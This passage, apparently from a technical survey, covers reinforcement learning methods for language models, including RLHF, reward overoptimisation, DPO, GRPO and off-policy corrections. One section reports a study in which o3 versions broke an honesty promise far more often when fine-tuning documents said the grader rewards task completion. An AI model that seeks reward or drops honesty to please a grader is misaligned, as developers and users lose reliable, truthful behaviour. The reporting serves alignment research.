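| Labellers preferred the trained model to... | Reddit posts | News articles |
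|---|---|---|
| A supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. This made its summaries accurate, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 8 of 30 for the supervised model. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Training had worked well by the labellers' standard, but that standard differed somewhat from the researchers' own. Labellers matched the researchers' choice among four summaries 46% of the time, while the researchers matched one another about 60% of the time.

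Stiennon and colleagues put more work into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions and monitored their choices, and the labellers agreed with the researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time. They also used larger models and started PPO from a model already trained on human-written summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better, at about 65% after an adjustment for length. Its summaries were longer than the supervised model's, which explained about a third of its lead.

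These results show that preference data can be very useful, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The PPO models benefited from thousands of hours of labelling that the supervised models didn't use. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to compare the PPO models with a supervised model trained on new high-quality summaries that had taken as much labour to write.

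OpenAI soon applied the method beyond summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons of responses to a wide range of instructions. Labellers found its responses more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably.

### When the reward goes too far

Summarisation policies can exploit flaws in a reward model, much as translation models exploited learned metrics. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. Quality also peaked and then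 fell when they picked the best of many samples by ROUGE, and this peak came sooner and was much lower than with a reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this overoptimisation and measures it without human labellers. A "gold" reward model plays the part of the people, and a second, imperfect reward model learns from its choices. Because the gold model can score any output, the true reward is known throughout training. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning roughly follows

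$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55. In this formula the peak always comes at about 14% of the divergence at which the whole gain has gone. The formula can't tell developers in advance when to stop, though, since they would need the true reward to estimate $a$ and $b$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

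Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that the true reward rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

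Overoptimisation produces bad outputs that a careful reader can notice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied reward-seeking, which can go unnoticed when outputs are good. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal.

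To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users', researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the code changes with the grader's stated preference, the model is following that preference rather than the users'. The documents must give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. The method correctly identified the favoured party in test models that had learned to please a known one.

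Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
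|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before training on any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well. Later versions also sided with the grader more often across 14 coding evaluations. Their response to conflicts between other parties changed much less, so they probably hadn't just become better at absorbing documents.

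The honesty test compares only two stages of one run, and the grader was an automated checker, not a model of human preferences. Still, the result shows a limit on what a better reward can achieve. A more accurate grader reduces overoptimisation, but a reward-seeking model could get high scores from that grader too.

### REINFORCE from a strong start

PPO keeps up to four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. *Back to Basics* argues that much of this is unnecessary for fine-tuning on preferences. PPO's safeguards come from settings such as robotics and games, where training starts from a random policy and a bad update can ruin it. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less and the gradient is less noisy.

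Two experiments support this. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in PPO, the reward rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased to 1, the setting with the most noise and the least bias. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results, if anything. They then dropped the value network. Their best method, RLOO, samples $k$ responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k - 1$ as the baseline for each. If four summaries score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of 4/3, the worst has an advantage of −4/3, and the middle two have an advantage of 0.

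The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's outputs to the reference summary or, in dialogue, to the response people had preferred:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

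PPO's low score with Llama probably overstates the difference. Its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO, so that run may have gone wrong. On summaries, REINFORCE led PPO by only 3 points. Still, REINFORCE did at least as well as PPO in every comparison. The authors acknowledge that they didn't check for overoptimisation or compare GPT-4's judgments with people's.

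REINFORCE is stable here because probability is concentrated, which Choshen and colleagues saw as an obstacle to finding better tokens in translation. Clipping was also unimportant partly because the samples were nearly on-policy, so this experiment can't show that clipping is safe to drop when samples come from a much older model.

### Online rewards against offline likelihood

If plain REINFORCE is enough, perhaps reinforcement learning isn't needed at all. DPO trains directly on stored comparisons with the loss

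$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $R$. Minimising it is still maximum likelihood estimation, but of people's choices between texts instead of the texts themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimising the language model against it gives the same result.

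The core of the argument is short. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that DPO can, and that the best fit to the comparisons is $\hat{R} = \beta \log(\hat{\pi}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\hat{\pi}$. The optimal policy for that reward, with the KL penalty, is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat{R}/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\hat{\pi}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \hat{\pi}$$

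Reinforcement learning recovers the same policy that DPO would have found directly. The proof assumes that both stages reach an exact optimum, that the policy network can represent the best policies, and that both methods choose from the same set of reward functions. It makes no assumption about the number of comparisons or how well they cover the possible outputs.

There is also a more general argument from information theory. The reward model learns only from the stored comparisons and its starting model, and the policy's new samples contain no further human judgments. (This wouldn't hold if people labelled the new samples, or if a program checked them against correct answers.)

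Yet online training won in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, the same starting model and the DPO loss throughout. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new training pair. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these rates at which GPT-4o preferred the results to human-written summaries:

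| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The smaller model reached only 52.2% after a second pass of offline DPO, so extra training steps don't explain the whole difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added about half a point, which is evidence against the idea that more samples simply make the optimisation easier. Every run used the DPO loss, so the experiment compares online with offline data, not policy gradients with DPO.

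Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap arises because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, so if a fairly simple rule describes what makes a summary good, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches through all policies. DPO's task is harder because it must learn next-token probabilities, and the best ones depend on every possible continuation. By this argument, learning soft Q-values from the same comparisons is as hard as DPO's task, because soft Q-values completely determine the policy.

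The explanation rests on three assumptions: the reward is simpler than the policy it implies, the network learns simpler functions from less data, and reinforcement learning gets close to the best policy for the learned reward. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones did, which supports the first assumption. The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, and they take this to mean that the full dataset is still far too small to determine the best policy.

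They also tested two tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary that the model can't see, online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. Exposure bias also predicts little benefit for two-word outputs, because the prefix is too short to leave much room for mistakes. And a reward model that isn't given the reference summary may predict ROUGE-L too poorly to be useful, whatever the reason online training works elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover from mistakes matters much, since a language model can't delete its tokens. He and colleagues' experiments weaken that objection, because their model often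 recovered from a bad prefix without deleting anything.

Online training may also help a model keep its earlier knowledge and skills, which a win rate on one task can't measure. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared models that performed similarly on a new task, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Many policies can solve that task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away.

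## Policy gradients on reasoning tasks with checkable answers

A reward model trained on human preferences has errors that long training can exploit. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer instead, which makes much longer training runs worthwhile. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers raised this to 86.7%.

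R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages that alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The last stage also used learned reward models for general requests, only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps because longer training on a preference reward risked reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about two points more than R1-Zero.

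### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to each question, and each response gets an advantage by comparison with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and the others get −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

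Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training therefore reinforces wrong steps in solutions that reach the correct answer and discourages sound steps in solutions that don't. These errors partly average out over many samples, since sound steps are more common in correct solutions.

GRPO then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_1 + \dots + C_G}{G}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t c_{i,t}$$

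where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped expression for its token $t$, with importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The KL penalty is a separate term here, whereas in PPO it was part of the reward. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to just 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ in the formula for the optimal policy is $e^{1000}$, so the penalty hardly restrained the final result. It mostly slowed the model's movement between replacements.

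GRPO has no value network. DeepSeek argues that the final reward is especially hard to predict from a partial solution when the model may later revise what it has written. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the value network. *Back to Basics* also found that $\lambda = 1$ worked better when training on human preferences.

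If all the responses in a group have the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. At that group size, a problem the model solves 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of producing no correct solutions, and a problem it solves 99% of the time has the same chance of producing only correct ones.

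### Reproducing the result

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University first got only 30% on AIME 2024 when they applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, although DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same pretrained model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised the score to 50%, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek:

| Training, with each change added to the previous ones | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
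| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Penalise responses gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups with equal rewards | 50% |

The clipping change addressed entropy collapse, in which the responses to a question became nearly identical early in training. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Raising a token from 0.01 to 0.5 takes roughly 22 batches at a limit of 1.2 and 16 at 1.28. DeepSeek had used a much higher limit in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, setting $\epsilon$ to 10, and warned that a low value removes the gradient for many tokens.

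In GRPO, dividing by the response length $|y_i|$ makes a token in a 10,000-token response count 1% as much as a token in a 100-token response, so training barely discourages long stretches of gibberish. Giving every token equal weight fixes this.

The largest gain, eight points, came with dynamic sampling, which discards groups of responses that all received the same reward and generates more until the batch is full. The changes were added one at a time in a fixed order, so part of that gain may depend on the earlier changes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling mostly discards the hardest and easiest questions, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes adjusting the number of responses for each question instead.

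### Why the samples don't match the policy

DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had changed 15 times before it learned from the last batch. Asynchronous systems update the policy even while responses are being generated, so training doesn't have to wait for the longest response to finish.

The numerical mismatch between the generating and training software exists even before the first update. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces part of it to how the two programs round intermediate results. Both may store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits, but round at different points in the calculation. For example, a program that rounds 1.003 to 1 before multiplying by 100 gets 100, while one that multiplies first and then rounds 100.3 gets 100.5.

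The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts process a token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the two programs' outputs differed only slightly for an ordinary dense model but sometimes sharply for a mixture-of-experts model. Updating the model's weights can also change which experts process a token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts active on the same response.

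Small differences in token probabilities can compound, because a response's importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. A 1,000-token response has a ratio of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, if every token is 1% more probable under the current policy than under the one that wrote the text, and about 0.00004 if every token is 1% less probable. Random deviations have less effect because they partly cancel. Independent deviations of about 1% per token typically change the response's ratio by a factor of 1.4, and deviations of 10% by a factor of about 24.

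Such ratios can leave a large batch with very little information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one weight is 20 and the other seven are 1, the effective sample size is $27^2/407 \approx 1.8$, so the gradient is about as noisy as an average of two responses.

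### Bias or variance

In the two-token example, suppose an older policy chose b with probability 0.1 at each step and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.2. The importance ratio of "bb" is 2 × 2 = 4. Without a baseline, the true gradient for the first-step logit of b is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Weighting the old samples by the full ratio gives this value on average, since 0.01 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.032. Weighting the first token by only its own ratio gives 0.01 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.016, half the true value, because that ratio leaves out the increase in the probability of the second b.

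The full ratio is unbiased but can vary enormously, while token ratios vary less but give a biased gradient. Capping or clipping reduces the variance further and adds more bias. The table compares the weights for a 1,000-token response in which every token's ratio is 1.01:

| Weight | Value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence ratio | About 21,000 | One response can dominate the batch |
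| Full ratio capped at 8 | 8 | Responses that have become much more probable count too little |
| Token ratios | 1.01 for each token | Each token's weight ignores changes in the rest of the response |
| Length-normalised sequence ratio | 1.01 for every token | It hardly corrects for the change in the response's probability |

Even token ratios can be too noisy. Yu and colleagues write a token's ratio as $k = p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$, where $p$ is its probability in the training software and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.5 for one with probability 0.1. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on $p$, so a fixed cap on the ratio acts mainly on low-probability tokens, even when the programs disagree no more about them than about others. For a mixture-of-experts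 model after training, the bound on the error from exact token weights was more than twenty times the corresponding bound on the noise without any correction.

They therefore cap each ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant they choose, unrelated to PPO's $\lambda$. This had the best average score of the methods they tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models. But for nearly certain tokens, $\lambda(1-p)$ became smaller than the precision of the stored probabilities. Setting a minimum width raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

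Another option is to remove the mismatch itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16, which keeps more significant digits than BF16. It also points out that reweighting leaves a deployment gap, since the model weights that work best in the training software may not work best in the software that serves users. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training. These fixes reduce numerical mismatch but don't correct for samples generated by an older version of the model.

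### Whole-response ratios and softer clipping

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, blame GRPO's instability on its token ratios. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO also clips whole responses instead of single tokens. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct for a mismatch between distributions, and that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. The first argument is weak, because an importance weight is correct on average even with one sample per prefix, and training averages over many prefixes. GSPO's own weight also differs from the exact sequence ratio.

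The experiment is more persuasive. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, GSPO trained stably and learned faster than GRPO, which converged only when the old policy's choice of experts was replayed. GSPO did so even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Its clipping limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. GSPO's limits are less strict than they look because they apply to the geometric mean of the token probability ratios. When that mean is 1.0004, a 1,000-token response has become about 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times.

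The weights may contribute little to GSPO's performance. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly identical learning curves with and without them on a similar model, and attributes the benefit to clipping. The weights are so close to 1 that they can hardly affect the gradient. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, so it can't distinguish a segment that has changed a lot from the rest.

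Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, combine a sequence-level weight with a gradual version of clipping for each token. ("Soft" refers to the clipping and has nothing to do with soft Q-learning.) In their best version, a token's gradient is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\log \rho / \tau\right)^2}$$

as well as by a weight for the whole response. With $\tau = 0.2$, a token with a ratio of 1.01 keeps almost all of its gradient, one with a ratio of 1.22 keeps half and one with a ratio of 2 keeps about 8%. Tokens with negative advantages can have a different $\tau$.

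They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared their method with three others. GMPO combines a geometric mean with hard clipping, and SAPO uses soft clipping without a geometric mean:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 56.6% | 10.0% |
| GRPO | 84.5% | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| SAPO | 82.8% | 58.6% | 10.0% |
| GMPO | 88.8% | 65.0% | 13.3% |
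| Soft Sequence Policy Optimization | 91.6% | 66.6% | 20.0% |

The AIME lead over GMPO is two problems out of 30, and the last row is the best of five versions. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so the experiment can't show how well the method handles ratios that compound over thousands of tokens.

### Training on much older samples

Huang and colleagues studied what happens when generation lags several updates behind training. With a lag of ten updates, the effective sample size fell first, then the policy moved abruptly away from the one generating the samples, and accuracy dropped. Their method, VCPO, caps the full sequence ratio at 8 and adds two controls. It scales the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to on-policy training, so a fall to a quarter halves the learning rate. It also uses the baseline that minimises variance for weighted samples:

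$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. When all the weights are 1, this is the best constant baseline for REINFORCE.

| Task | Lag in updates | On-policy accuracy and GPU hours | VCPO accuracy and GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 10 | 38.4%, 143 | 41.9%, 90 |
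| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0%, 134 | 71.6%, 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7%, 420 | 27.8%, 169 |

The AIME run took 2.5 times fewer GPU hours, partly because it stopped after 220 steps instead of 300. Each step took about 1.8 times fewer GPU hours. In a separate test with a lag of 12, GSPO and several kinds of capping failed to prevent collapse, and the FP16 format only delayed it. VCPO stayed stable even at a lag of 128. All of these models were dense, so the results may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

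Weighting also leaves the advantages themselves out of date, as Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, point out. In the example with "bb", the missing factor of 2 came from judging the first b by how the older policy continued. Their method, coupled off-policy correction, uses a value network and multiplies the later terms of PPO's advantage estimate by clipped importance ratios $\bar{\rho}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate becomes

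$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \bar{\rho}_{t+1}\delta_{t+1} + \bar{\rho}_{t+2}\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Without clipping, the average advantage of an initial b rises from 0.09 to 0.19 if the value network has learned the older policy's values. The higher value is correct for that baseline because the current policy follows an initial b with a second b 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the older policy.

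The method also ignores a token's own gradient if its ratio is too far from 1. Hu and colleagues show that the errors from these two corrections multiply in the gradient's bias, so you can't choose their strengths separately. In their tests, loosening the advantage correction helped when the token filter was strict and hurt when the filter was loose.

| Method | Mathematics with tools, average | Search questions, average |
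|---|---|---|
| PPO, asynchronous | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Best other asynchronous method | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

The advantage correction accounts for 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. It brings back the value network that GRPO removed, but each training step still took about 40% less time than in synchronous PPO. The comparison didn't include VCPO, so it isn't clear which is better. KLPO and related regression methods go further and drop the importance ratio altogether.

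### New abilities or better odds

Stable training makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

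If training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 95% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to zero on another, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

GRPO's design makes this outcome plausible. A problem the model never solves provides no signal, and a group of 16 would contain a correct answer to the second problem only about 28% of the time. Entropy collapse and the peakiness effect also make the outcome more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. It concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

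But *DeepSeek-R1* also gives evidence for the other side. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although no one had shown it worked examples of this. These habits could let it solve problems that the original model would practically never solve, even if the original model already showed each habit occasionally.

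The rise in AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% fits either view. If the original model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, its pass@16 would have been about 93%, higher than R1-Zero's majority-vote score. If it always solved the same 15.6% of problems and no others, its pass@16 would have been 15.6%, and most of the problems R1-Zero solved would have been ones the original model never solved.

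More recent results are similarly ambiguous. On Countdown, VCPO raised accuracy from 1.6% to 41.9%. This could reflect a new ability, but if the original model's chance was the same on every puzzle, 64 attempts would have solved about 64% of them. Some of the original model's failures may also have been formatting errors. Pass@k is less reliable when $k$ is large, because checking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time.

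The distinction becomes less clear for long solutions. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is about $10^{-30}$, so it would almost certainly fail in any realistic number of attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the chance rises to 37%. Training has only concentrated probability on steps the model could already take, yet the model can now solve a problem that it had almost no chance of solving before.

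## Soft Q-learning for text generation with little good data

Policy gradients give an untrained model almost no useful signal, so MIXER and most of its successors start from a model trained on good reference texts. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, looked for a method that doesn't need such a model. It was meant for tasks where developers have a reward function but only texts of mixed quality, or no texts at all. Soft Q-learning suits these tasks because the same loss works on the model's own outputs and on texts from any other source.

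### Ordinary Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the highest reward still attainable after each token. The Q-values given earlier for the two-token example were averages under the reference policy. In Q-learning, a token's value assumes the best possible continuation, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding token $a$ to prefix $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is zero unless $a$ ends the text. For a token that ends the text, the second term drops out. Choosing b after "b" earns 1, so an initial b also has a Q-value of 1, while an initial a has a Q-value of 0. A model that always picks the token with the highest Q-value writes "bb".

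A network can learn these values by minimising the squared difference between the two sides:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(r_t + \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every training step. The training text can come from anywhere, because the target depends on the best next token, not the one the writer chose. Even in the text "ba", the first b gets a target of 1 once the network has learned that a second b would have earned the reward.

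In practice, this works poorly on text. The targets are bootstrapped, so when the reward comes only at the end, 99 of the 100 targets in a 100-token text contain no observed reward and little besides the network's own estimates. The reward also takes many updates to affect the values of early tokens. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first update changes only the last token's value and the second reaches the token before it, so a 100-token text needs 100 updates before the first token's value reflects the reward.

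A large vocabulary makes this problem worse. Guo and colleagues point out that the loss at each position contains the Q-value of only one token out of perhaps 10,000, so the other values change only as a side effect. The maximum is taken over all of them and tends to select an estimate that is too high. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 10,000 is on average about 0.39 too high even when all the true values are equal. Bahdanau and colleagues had found a similar problem in translation, where their critic gave rare words values that were too high.

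Experiments on finding paths through a graph suggest that the main obstacle is the reward arriving only at the end. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that Q-learning with a reward only for the outcome fell to near-zero accuracy, even on the training problems. With rewards for intermediate steps, Q-learning matched policy gradients on the training problems and did much better on the test problems. It also worked about as well off-policy as on-policy.

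### From an entropy bonus to logits as Q-values

Soft Q-learning adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. At each prefix $s$, the bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the next-token distribution. The entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over tokens $a$ drawn from that distribution. It is 0.69 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and 0 when one token has probability 1.

Let $Q(s,a)$ now include all later bonuses as well as the reward. The best policy at prefix $s$ then maximises

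$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective for whole outputs, and the same algebra solves it. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the result for general sequences of actions. For text without discounting, it is

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

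The first and last of these are the soft Bellman equations. The first equation replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum that approaches it as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

With $\alpha = 1$, the middle equation is the softmax that a language model already uses to turn logits into probabilities, so Guo and colleagues treat the model's logits as its Q-values. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doesn't restrict the method, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\alpha$ by 10. The value of a prefix is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so the method needs no separate value network. The model can also generate text as usual by sampling from its softmax.

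The entropy bonus alone pulls the policy towards choosing all tokens equally often. In the two-token example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives "bb" a probability of 71% and each other output 9.6%, whatever the reference policy was. This is a serious problem with a real vocabulary, because a single good sequence among the $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sequences needs a reward of about $92\alpha$ to be as probable as all the others together.

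Adding $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to the reward for each token solves this. The objective becomes

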